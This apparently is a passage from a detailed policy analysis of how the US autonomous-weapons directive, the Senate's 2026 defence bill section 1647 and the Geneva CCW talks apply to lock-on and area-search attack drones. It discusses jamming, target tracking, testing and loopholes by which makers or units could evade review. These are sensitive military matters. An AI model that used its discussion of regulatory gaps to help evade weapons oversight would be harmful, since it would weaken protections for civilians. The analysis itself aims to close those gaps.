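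The third row comes from a provision for homing missiles that lock on after launch. The directive classes them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. The same drone, running the same software, could therefore belong in either the third or the fourth row. It would be semi-autonomous if the crew sent it after a particular convoy that they knew was alone on a closed road, but autonomous if they sent it down a public road to see what was there.

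The exemption also depends on what the military intends. Just Security observes that some weapons can already operate autonomously, but armed forces field them as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. For example, the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack.

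If the Army bought a drone with a search mode and ordered soldiers not to use that mode, it could argue that the drone had no intended autonomous mode. A squad might then carry a weapon capable of area search that no senior official had reviewed, and only the order would keep soldiers from using the search mode.

### The tank formation that scatters

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, once an operator has selected it. This rule is clear while the formation stays together.

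Just Security describes a case in which a reconnaissance aircraft spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to take cover. According to the article, it is unclear whether the drones may search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even if they stay inside the area the brigade gave them, and such a search would arguably break the link with the original human decision.

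A tank driving across country at 30 kilometres an hour could be 10 kilometres from where it was sighted by the time the swarm takes off. The swarm would then have to search a circle of about 314 square kilometres, roughly twice the area that LOCAAS, the cancelled American search weapon, could cover. If the swarm arrived five minutes after the sighting, the circle would be only about 20 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, so an attack on a sighted target group can quickly become a search over a large area.

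The drones also can't tell which formation a tank belongs to. Their software may identify the model, but another tank of that model could belong to a different unit or have a crew that is trying to surrender. This means the swarm is attacking a type of target within an area, which the directive treats as autonomous. The brigade could avoid this by having reconnaissance drones follow each tank and send its position to the swarm, so that the swarm attacks the same tanks that a person chose.

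The directive partly answers this by requiring even a semi-autonomous weapon to stop or ask for instructions if it can't complete the attack as its commander intended. A commander who meant to hit the tanks only where the aircraft saw them would want the swarm to stop. But a commander might intend to destroy the tanks wherever they went, and the directive sets no limit on how far the drones may go to do that.

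Officials have to settle this before fielding the weapon, because they classify it then rather than during each attack. They would need to know what the software does when a formation breaks up. If it keeps searching for similar tanks, it is safer to treat the swarm as autonomous and send it for senior review. The Pentagon could make the boundary clearer by setting a maximum distance, and a maximum time since a person or a tracking drone last saw the group.

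According to the article, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the first target would be responsible if the swarm later attacked unlawfully.

### Buying drones for every squad

On 10 July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (Department of Defense, 2025), that moved decisions about small drones down the chain of command. He wrote that American units lacked the small, lethal drones that modern combat requires, and that he was "delegating authorities to procure and operate drones from the bureaucracy to our warfighters". He told senior officers to overcome the bureaucracy's aversion to risk and wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance".

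The attached orders let colonels and Navy captains buy and test small drones themselves. A colonel often commands a brigade, so this gave American brigades some of the authority to buy drones that Ukrainian brigades have. Breaking Defense reported that troops could also modify small drones in the field, and that every Army squad was to have small one-way attack drones by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year. According to NGAUS, the association of National Guard officers, the services also had to set up experimental drone units by September 2025, and forces in the Indo-Pacific were to receive drones first.

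The Pentagon also now counts its smallest drones, those weighing up to about 25 kilograms, as consumable goods, more like ammunition than durable equipment, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New DoD Policy*. This makes sense for a drone that explodes on its first mission, but it may leave fewer of the individual records that an investigator would need to find out what software a drone had carried.

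There seems to be no public count of how many squads had attack drones by the deadline, but the available evidence suggests slow progress. In a memorandum of 29 June 2026, three months before the deadline, Hegseth conceded that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale". On the day of the deadline, Vincent (2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*) still described severe technical and structural bottlenecks.

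The Pentagon did ask manufacturers for many more drones in a follow-on plan, which the U.S. Army describes in *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. At the rate RBC-Ukraine estimated for 2026, Ukrainian factories would make 300,000 FPV drones in about two weeks.

The directive remained in force throughout, so a colonel who buys a drone with area search still needs senior approval before giving it to troops for operations. Most of the drones a squad is likely to receive would not need that approval, because pilots fly them by hand or lock them on to the target.

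### Back towards the centre

The Pentagon began to take back some of these decisions in the summer of 2026. Hegseth's June memorandum, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (Department of War, 2026), put one manager in charge of most drone programmes. The manager oversees the drones and their autonomy and swarming software, can stop the fielding of any system as far as the law allows, and runs the online marketplaces where units find drones. Nobody may open a new marketplace without the manager's approval.

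A manager with these powers could check a guidance module once on behalf of every unit that uses it. But Hegseth created the post mainly to speed up fielding. The Deputy Secretary, who can waive the senior review, chairs the manager's executive board. Three of the four officials who carry out the reviews also sit on the board. Reviews may go faster if these officials already know the drones, but the arrangement also makes the same people responsible for hurrying weapons into service and deciding when to hold one back.

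On 30 September, the day of the squad deadline, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. A four-star officer will lead it, and it will have "service-like authorities", which normally include developing and buying equipment. Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, aims for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to the team's latest memorandum, dated 30 November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send President Donald Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

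The command needs legislation from Congress. If Congress doesn't act, the memorandum suggests that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

Hegseth wants a single headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone work, but he also wants to move decisions and money closer to front-line units. Ukraine similarly has a central drone command whose best units still choose their own equipment.

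The new Autonomous Warfare Command could close a gap in the directive, which splits responsibility for autonomous weapons. The military departments must submit the weapons for review, while the commanders who use them in combat must prevent unapproved modifications. Special Operations Command, which has powers like those of a military service, already has both duties. If the Pentagon gave both to Autonomous Warfare Command, one headquarters would be responsible for how a drone's software behaved both when the military bought it and after a unit changed it.

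### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly about adopting AI faster. It also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and to be used in a way that respects the chain of command.

The deadline was 3 September. By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new text, so the 2023 directive is still the latest public one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a version it has not released.

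The order contains only hints about what might change. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Read literally, this would be stricter than the present directive, because nobody can monitor or correct a single drone after jamming cuts its link. The White House probably meant the system as a whole, which engineers can correct between flights. An update that adopted the definition would need to specify whether it applies to each drone in flight or to the system as a whole.

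Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, worried that the Pentagon would weaken the directive in its hurry. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops and civilians in allied countries. He also warned that an enemy might trick a poorly tested drone into hitting civilians in a country that hosts American forces, so that that country's government would restrict or close the bases. He asked for answers by 26 June. In the week after the letter, NOTUS reported that he had received none.

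Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusted the military to put reliability first. Soldiers have a strong reason to reject a weapon that might attack them, but less reason to reject one whose likely victims are civilians ten kilometres away whom they never see.

### A workable standard or a vague one

Horowitz argues that the directive allows useful autonomy without unduly burdening the armed forces. It doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon or restrict research or prototypes. The senior review uses a simple checklist drawn mostly from rules that every weapon must already meet. He also thinks a review can make troops more willing to trust an unfamiliar weapon.

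Horowitz gives examples of how the standard might work. A pilot could fire a missile that uses image recognition to find an enemy aircraft and can't be called back. The commander who authorised the attack and the pilot who fired would both have exercised judgment, as they do with today's radar-guided missiles. An autonomous tank would be much harder to approve, because it could meet so many kinds of object on the ground. As a rule of thumb, Horowitz considers autonomy easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, where there is less for the software to confuse. By that rule, area search by squad drones is one of the hardest cases to justify, because they fly low over roads, trees and houses.

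Critics think the directive leaves too much to the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* warns that it could make these weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them. Some experts in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) also saw the revision as permission to proceed. The two sides therefore partly agree about what the directive does but disagree about whether that is good.

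The review's record does little to settle the argument. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. In roughly a decade, it had produced no decisions to show what "appropriate" meant. Developers may have had no suitable weapons, classified their weapons as semi-autonomous, or believed the directive banned autonomous ones. Horowitz says many people in the Pentagon believed there was a ban.

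Officials have since refused to discuss which weapons they have reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as still "largely unforthcoming" on the subject. The Pentagon could publish how many systems it has approved, rejected or exempted by waiver without revealing any weapon's weaknesses, which it may have good reasons to keep secret.

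Horowitz is right that the procedure can work, because an inspector can check whether the right three officials signed an approval and whether lawyers had seen the weapon. But the critics are right about the standard. An inspector would struggle to prove that a sergeant exercised an inappropriate level of judgment by sending a drone to search a village for trucks.

The directive already requires the under secretary for research to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and stating these as numbers would help. One threshold could be the largest acceptable share of civilian vehicles among those the software attacks, measured on the kind of road where the military plans to use it.

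The directive is also only departmental policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite or waive it. This is one reason the Senate's defence bill would put some of the directive's testing and reporting rules into law.

### When a unit changes the software

The directive most affects the decision to acquire autonomy. It defines fielding as making a weapon available for operations, however the military bought it, so a brigade can't avoid review by buying a finished drone from a shop. Such a drone may need only the second review, because the Pentagon did not develop it. But the directive makes the military departments responsible for requesting approval, so the colonel who buys the drone has to recognise its search mode and report it to them.

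A unit's own software change can also trigger senior review, depending on what the new software does. The directive expressly includes autonomous weapons made by modifying existing ones.

| Change | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Lock-on from 2,000 metres instead of 400 | No, because the pilot still picks the target |
| Better recognition of trucks on a lock-on drone | No, for the same reason |
| Area search added to a lock-on drone | Yes |
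| New type of target for an approved search drone | Yes, if it goes substantially beyond the approval |
| Area search tried only on a training range | Not before formal development or operational use |

A longer lock-on distance still lengthens the time a drone flies without a reliable human check. The directive requires legal review when the military modifies such a weapon, and further testing when its software changes after the first operational tests. So a corporal who extends the lock-on distance may not need approval from the three senior officials, but the change should still go through legal review and testing.

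Unapproved changes to a drone may go unreported, because the directive leaves it to theatre commanders to prevent them and doesn't require each drone to carry a record of its software. The July 2025 memorandum made unreported changes more likely by encouraging units to adapt their drones.

The directive's requirement for protection against tampering offers a practical remedy. The Pentagon could require targeting modules to run only software digitally signed by an approved office, while leaving units free to change frames, radios, batteries and explosives. A technician could still replace the whole module, but would find it hard to do so by accident or to describe it later as a minor adjustment.

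The directive gives the least guidance on the decision to switch on autonomy in an attack. Operators need training and clear procedures for turning each function on and off, and must follow the law of war and their orders about when they may fire. But the directive does not require anyone of a particular rank to approve an area search.

A Phalanx operator on a ship can see on radar what is approaching, but a squad leader who sends a drone to search a road several kilometres away may not know what traffic is currently there. A theatre commander could allow only battalion commanders with recent reconnaissance of the road to make that decision, but the directive doesn't require this.

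## The Senate's 2026 rules applied to a cheap drone

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write much of the Pentagon's directive into law, so the Pentagon could no longer change those parts on its own. The bill is the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets American military policy. Its section 1647, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), lists what operators must be able to do while an autonomous weapon is attacking. Several of these requirements depend on a working radio link, so they are hard to apply to an FPV drone that has just lost its link.

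### Where the rules came from

Most of the language in the rules came from Democrats. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June, and Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced another bill on 8 June. The committee's text largely follows the Reed-Coons bill and borrows heavily from Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority accepted the text into the main draft.

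Six design duties in section 1647 match Kelly's almost word for word, but the committee left out his strictest provisions. Kelly wanted the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to certify any weapon that can choose and attack targets unsupervised, after testers had tried to defeat it with jamming and false signals. He also wanted testers to repeat the tests after every significant software update.

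Under section 1647, the under secretary for research, or someone else the Secretary of Defense picks, would verify the weapon after consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The directive requires three senior officials to approve the weapon, so the proposed law is looser than existing policy on this point. Section 1647 would also make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy", and the same bill would create a combatant command for autonomous systems, as Breaking Defense (2026) reports.

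The bill has not become law. The committee approved it 18 to 9, but on 14 July it got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed to reach the Senate floor (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Democrats objected to the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026), not to the AI rules.

The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July. It arranged to attach a voter-identification bill that Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the committee's draft. There was no public sign of a Senate vote by early December, although Congress has on average enacted the defence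 bill by mid-November. The two chambers must also agree on one text, so section 1647 may change or be dropped.

### Whether the rules cover lock-on

Section 1647 covers AI that helps to acquire a target in a lethal attack, and its definition of acquisition includes tracking a target that someone has designated, as a guidance module like the TFL-1 does. The section can therefore apply to a drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked, even though such a drone seems to fall outside its definition of an autonomous weapon, which is much like the directive's.

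The drafters seem to have written one exemption for such modules. It covers terminal guidance to a particular target that a person chose "prior to or at the time of launch". A missile that a soldier locks onto a target before firing fits that description. An FPV pilot marks the target some minutes after take-off, so on a literal reading the drone isn't exempt. Pentagon lawyers might argue that lock-on counts as the launch.

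The exemption also applies only if the software does not discriminate among potential targets. A simple tracker that follows a patch of pixels would qualify. Software that recognises vehicles might not, so it could face stricter rules even though it is less likely to drift onto the wrong vehicle.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* avoided this problem by also setting requirements for semi-autonomous weapons, which include lock-on drones under the directive.

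### Four hundred metres without a link

Suppose that section 1647 does apply. A pilot locks on to a military truck, and jamming cuts the link when the drone is 400 metres from the truck. At 80 kilometres an hour, the drone will hit the truck 18 seconds later if the truck is stationary.

The duties formally fall on the Secretary of Defense, who would pass them on to manufacturers through contracts and to crews through training and orders. The table shows whether the drone could meet each duty, and whether a drone searching an area without a link could do so.

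| Duty | Lock-on drone after losing its link | Area search without a link | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Cannot | Cannot | Maker |
| Means to intervene or terminate | Cannot, but could break off by a preset rule | Cannot, but could stop at a preset time or boundary | Maker |
| Fail-safe for manual control | Cannot under jamming | Cannot | Maker |
| Information for the operator | Only until the link fails | Only before launch | Maker |
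| Records of target selection | Can, on the ground | Crew's settings only | Maker and crew |
| Realistic testing | Can | Can, with more difficulty | Pentagon testers |

Operators must be able to "supervise the operation of the weapon system during mission execution". The pilot can do this until the link fails. A second drone could film the last 18 seconds, but the crew could not intervene.

Commanders or operators must also be able to "intervene in or terminate the use of force" at "all stages" of the mission. Kelly's bill lacked the words "at all stages", so the committee's text is stricter on this point. Without a link, the pilot can't intervene, and the maker could offer only a preset rule for when the drone breaks off its attack. If the drone broke off whenever the link failed, the guidance would be pointless, but it would still resist jamming if it broke off only when the software lost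 track of the truck.

The effect of that rule depends on how long the drone waits after losing sight of its target. A truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour disappears for about two seconds behind a building 30 metres wide. A drone set to give up after one second would break off before a farmer's truck came out on the other side, while one set to wait three seconds might hit it. But the shorter limit would also waste drones whenever trees briefly hid the right truck. Neither setting would protect a child who stepped into the road beside the truck, because the software would still be tracking the truck correctly.

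The third duty is to include "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control when autonomous systems are degraded, jammed, spoofed". The drafters seem to have pictured a person taking over when software fails. On this drone, the software takes over when jamming cuts off manual control. Climbing after the link failed might restore a signal blocked by a hill, but a nearby jammer would probably still drown out the signal.

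A fibre-optic cable would let a drone meet all three duties for as long as the cable stayed intact. The same bill could make such cables more expensive, because section 846 would prohibit the Pentagon from using Chinese-made optical fibre.

The drone must also provide "sufficient information regarding weapon system status and decision logic" for operators to understand and control it. The pilot needs this most before lock-on. The screen could show which object the software has outlined, the strength of the link and the seconds to impact. A pilot who saw a weak signal and 18 seconds to impact would know he probably couldn't call off the attack after lock-on.

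These design duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the first three only "when appropriate given system design". Another part of section 1647 requires operators, without such qualifications, to retain "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended or illegal ways. If "deployed systems" means each drone in flight, the jammed drone violates this requirement, but if it means every drone of that model, an order to stop flying them would be enough. President Trump's June order on military AI has the same ambiguity.

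### When the drone picks the truck

In an area search, nobody has approved the particular truck before the drone loses its link, so preset limits matter more. Before prototyping or formal development, officials would have to verify that the design follows a rule already in the directive, that the weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get new instructions. A drone without a link can't get new instructions, so it must break off if it can't finish within those limits. The maker would have to build in a timer and a boundary, and the boundary works only if the drone can still determine its position when jamming blocks satellite navigation.

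A maker might argue that such a drone isn't an autonomous weapon. Section 1647 doesn't count a weapon as autonomous "solely because" it uses terminal guidance towards a "target class designated by a human operator" before or at launch, and "any truck" is a class. Under the directive, an operator can't select a whole class of targets in this way.

The argument should fail, because searching a square on the map involves more than terminal guidance. Even if it succeeded, the rules on AI that acquires targets would probably cover the software. But the label would affect testing. Section 1647 ranks autonomous weapons by the danger to human life if they malfunction, and other AI by the danger to data and the mission. Only the higher rank requires the full set of tests. An explosive drone would clearly get that rank as a weapon, but its software might not if the Pentagon treated the software only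 as an AI capability.

### Records that outlast the drone

The weapon must maintain "records of target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" that are good enough for a later review. The drone blows up, but most of these records don't have to be stored on board. A pilot can lock on only while the link works, so the image where he marked the truck and the command he sent pass through his equipment on the ground. The maker could program that equipment to save them automatically, along with the time and the software version. The crew would have to keep the files and hand them in.

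Only the last 18 seconds would be missing. Those files could show whether the pilot chose a military truck, but not whether the drone hit it. Film from a reconnaissance drone might show that. A memory chip may also survive the explosion, but someone would have to fetch it from enemy territory.

In area search, the software selects the truck after the link is lost, so the record of that choice usually disappears with the drone. The crew's settings, including the search area and target type, would survive on the ground. Investigators could use them to judge the crew's decision, but they might never find out why the software selected that truck.

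Section 1647 would also create a central repository of incidents. Units would report failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, including cases where a weapon selected a target against its commander's intent but didn't attack it. The Pentagon would model the repository on aviation safety reporting as far as practicable.

Airline pilots usually know when they have had a near miss, and their aircraft carry recorders. If a drone's lock jumped to another target after the link failed, its crew would know only that the drone hadn't come back, which is also what happens when an attack succeeds. The repository would miss many of these errors unless units filmed a sample of strikes from another drone. Section 1647 also doesn't require units to report their total number of flights. Without that number, analysts couldn't tell whether ten strikes on the wrong trucks in a month came from a faulty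 module or from more flights than usual.

Crews may also have reasons to keep quiet. Operators could raise concerns about a weapon's reliability "without fear of reprisal", but a crew that reported hitting a farmer's truck might be providing evidence against itself. Section 1647 does not specify whether investigators could use such a report. The repository would still be useful for faults that appear in training or while the link is working, because other brigades could learn about a fault before they had the same accident.

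### Who would do the testing

A cheap drone could meet the testing requirement more easily than most of the other requirements. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks weapons independently of the programmes that buy them, would have to ensure that each system works in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". For a lock-on drone, that would mean testing it against moving trucks in mixed traffic while someone tries to jam it.

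To be 95% confident that the lock jumps to another vehicle in fewer than 1% of attacks, testers would need about 300 attacks without a jump. Even if every drone crashed, 300 drones at the Vyriy-10's price of $448 would cost about $134,000. American drones would probably cost more, and the test ranges, jammers and analysts might well cost more than the drones. Testing area search would be harder because the result would depend on the mix of traffic, so testers would have to repeat the trials on several kinds of road.

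A maker that released a software update every month would need 3,600 flights a year if each version went through the whole test. Section 1647 encourages automated tools, so testers could check most updates on recorded video and fly only those that changed how the software follows a target.

The Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. Congress may reject the cut. If it accepted both the cut and section 1647, the office would have more weapons to test with a third of the money. The Director could delegate the testing, probably to the military services, but they are also waiting for the drones.

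Approvals could also become outdated. Each would last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant", a term section 1647 doesn't define. A maker could present each update as similar to the one before it, even if the updates together raised the lock-on distance from 400 metres to 2,000.

### The case for the rules and the ways around them

Supporters want a law because the Pentagon can change its own policy, and in June Trump ordered it to update the directive. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) says Kelly's provision would effectively override that order by keeping people in the chain of decisions that leads to a strike. That overstates the provision's effect, because section 1647 allows lethal autonomous weapons and doesn't require a person to approve each strike. But it would prevent the Pentagon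 from dropping the reviews, tests and records on its own authority, and would require annual reports to Congress until 2037.

Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that the United States could be legally and ethically exposed if autonomous weapons killed civilians and no person had clearly made the decision. Saved lock-on records would reduce that risk, at least for drones whose pilots choose the target. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

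The main objection to the rules is that they would slow fielding. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that the Senate is sometimes more rigid than the House on defence innovation in general. If Russian or Chinese jammers changed this month, a squad waiting for 300 test flights and a legal review might have to fight with software that no longer worked, and soldiers could die as a result.

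But some of the most useful safeguards would add little delay. Saving the lock-on picture and breaking off the attack when the lock is lost mostly require software that a maker would write once. Area search already needs senior review under the directive. Section 1647 states that it doesn't prevent "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in a crisis, conflict or war. That provision answers much of the objection, but it could also let the Pentagon set the rules aside in the wars it is buying the drones for.

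A bigger problem may be that makers could comply with the rules without keeping the drone under human control. The rules require supervision, intervention and manual control only "when appropriate given system design". A company could remove the pilot's control by building a drone without an antenna, like Russia's new Molniya, and then argue that none of the three was appropriate for that design.

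Congress could prevent this by requiring preset limits on any weapon that may lose its link, such as a maximum time between the last human check and impact. A 20-second limit would allow the lock-on drone to attack from 400 metres but not from a kilometre. Inspectors could verify the limit on a test range, and would have to repeat the test whenever the maker or a unit changed the software.

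## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The American rules bind only American forces. Governments have tried to agree on rules for all armies through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties can choose which protocols to join, but they adopt new ones by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. In November 2026, Russia blocked negotiations on a binding treaty, and the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument that may turn out to be voluntary.

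The parties first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), which agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. Supporters of a treaty failed to open negotiations at the 2021 Review Conference, and the group's new task was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023, the parties asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This meant a list of what an agreement might contain, with no promise to write one. The group spent 30 days of formal meetings on the list between 2024 and September 2026, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

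### What the experts agreed in September

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. For the first time, the parties had a common description of a lethal autonomous weapon, though only a working one for the talks. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described such a weapon as a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks.

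According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said that under the final version, whether a weapon is covered depends on its capability, whatever its designers built it for. An exception applies when the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or group of targets themselves. A formation they have identified counts as a specific group, but a class of objects from which the weapon chooses does not.

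Norway had given examples three days earlier, in the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It said that an enemy vehicle with a known number plate would be a specific target and a convoy of tanks on a particular road would be a specific group, but that "enemy vehicles" in general would be neither.

This is close to the line in the American directive, but a drone whose crews have orders not to use its search mode might not need senior review under the directive and still count as autonomous under the Geneva description. The exception could also be read to exclude such a drone from that description whenever its pilot locks on to a target. The chair's statement allows both readings.

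The report also affirms that control and human judgment are needed to comply with the law of war. Earlier drafts used the phrase "human judgement and control". Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey stated for the record that it did not read this as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a pilot could lock a drone on to a truck and then lose the link without breaking any new standard.

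Much else was cut in the last week. Brazil, Ireland and Norway listed the losses at a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They included requirements that weapons be predictable and reliable, and that people be able to trace how a weapon reached a decision. A ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit was also cut. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the result "significantly watered down". Some of the resistance may have been technical, since one delegation pointed out in another United Nations transcript that words such as "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings.

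For small units, the most important loss was the duty to review modified weapons. The December draft would have required states to review any change that significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. This would have applied when a technician added area search to a lock-on drone. The United States said the group needed more time to work out when and how to review modifications. Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted this part of the draft made binding law. Even if it had been, reviewers could have checked a workshop's change only if someone reported it.

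### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Supporters of a treaty had wide backing going into the Review Conference. In October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Such a vote commits a government to little, so stated readiness to negotiate is a better measure of support. According to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. They included 66 CCW parties, just over half of the convention's total.

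The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had used a similar tactic two years earlier, when it refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the parties restricted observers, so that year's meeting took place informally (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024). The parties again met informally in 2026 to get around the dispute.

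They then spent the week rewriting one sentence, which would define the experts' task. The table is based on Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| When | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
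| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Most of the concessions came from the majority. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given him no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The experts are to report back in 2028.

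The verb matters less than one might expect after an all-night argument over it. In 2019, the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the committee produced a binding treaty. Losing the reference to prohibitions and restrictions, and any commitment to a binding result, was more serious.

Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward" in a statement quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risks, called it "an empty agreement". The talks have made some progress since 2021, as the experts' task has moved from possible measures to elements of an instrument and now to the instrument itself. Supporters can therefore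 propose treaty language in 2027, but Russia and the United States will be able to veto it in 2028, as they could in November.

### Where the governments stand

Russia said in September that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. But Russia wants the talks to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto.

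The United States was more willing to discuss details. It praised the new description and asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In November, it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. It argues that states still disagree about how existing law applies, so a treaty written now might settle questions they do not yet understand. This argument is less persuasive because the talks are not new.

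Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The African parties had also called for negotiations. Austria argued in September that more deliberation would not settle the issues the experts had failed to resolve. The Red Cross, which also wanted a treaty within a year, told the parties that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done".

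The large European states were divided. France said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. Stanciuc reports that in November France suggested a "hybrid document", only part of which would bind states, while Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Britain asked for a mandate that could win broad support, and two EU diplomats told Politico it was among the states resisting binding rules.

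China supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted the parties to agree on the next mandate by consensus. In the debate on the definition, it opposed one proposed phrase because it did not want to include weapons that targets set off passively, which armies have long used.

Ukraine has more at stake than most parties, because a treaty that required a working link until impact would stop its crews from using the TFL-1. A treaty based on September's description would still allow lock-on, and the Ukrainian ministry's rules reportedly already prohibit fully autonomous operation. Under the second treaty, Ukraine would therefore give up little that it now uses openly, but it could not later use area search against infantry.

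### Three weapons under the proposed rules

None of the proposed rules is binding yet, but the December draft and ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) are detailed enough to test on a lock-on FPV drone, an area-search drone and an anti-drone turret.

The first proposal would ban the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. The second, from the Red Cross, would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that armed groups or police could acquire or modify them.

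Other autonomous weapons would be legal within limits. The December draft would have states restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The Red Cross would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus, which becomes a lawful target while it carries troops but may be carrying civilians again by the time a drone finds it.

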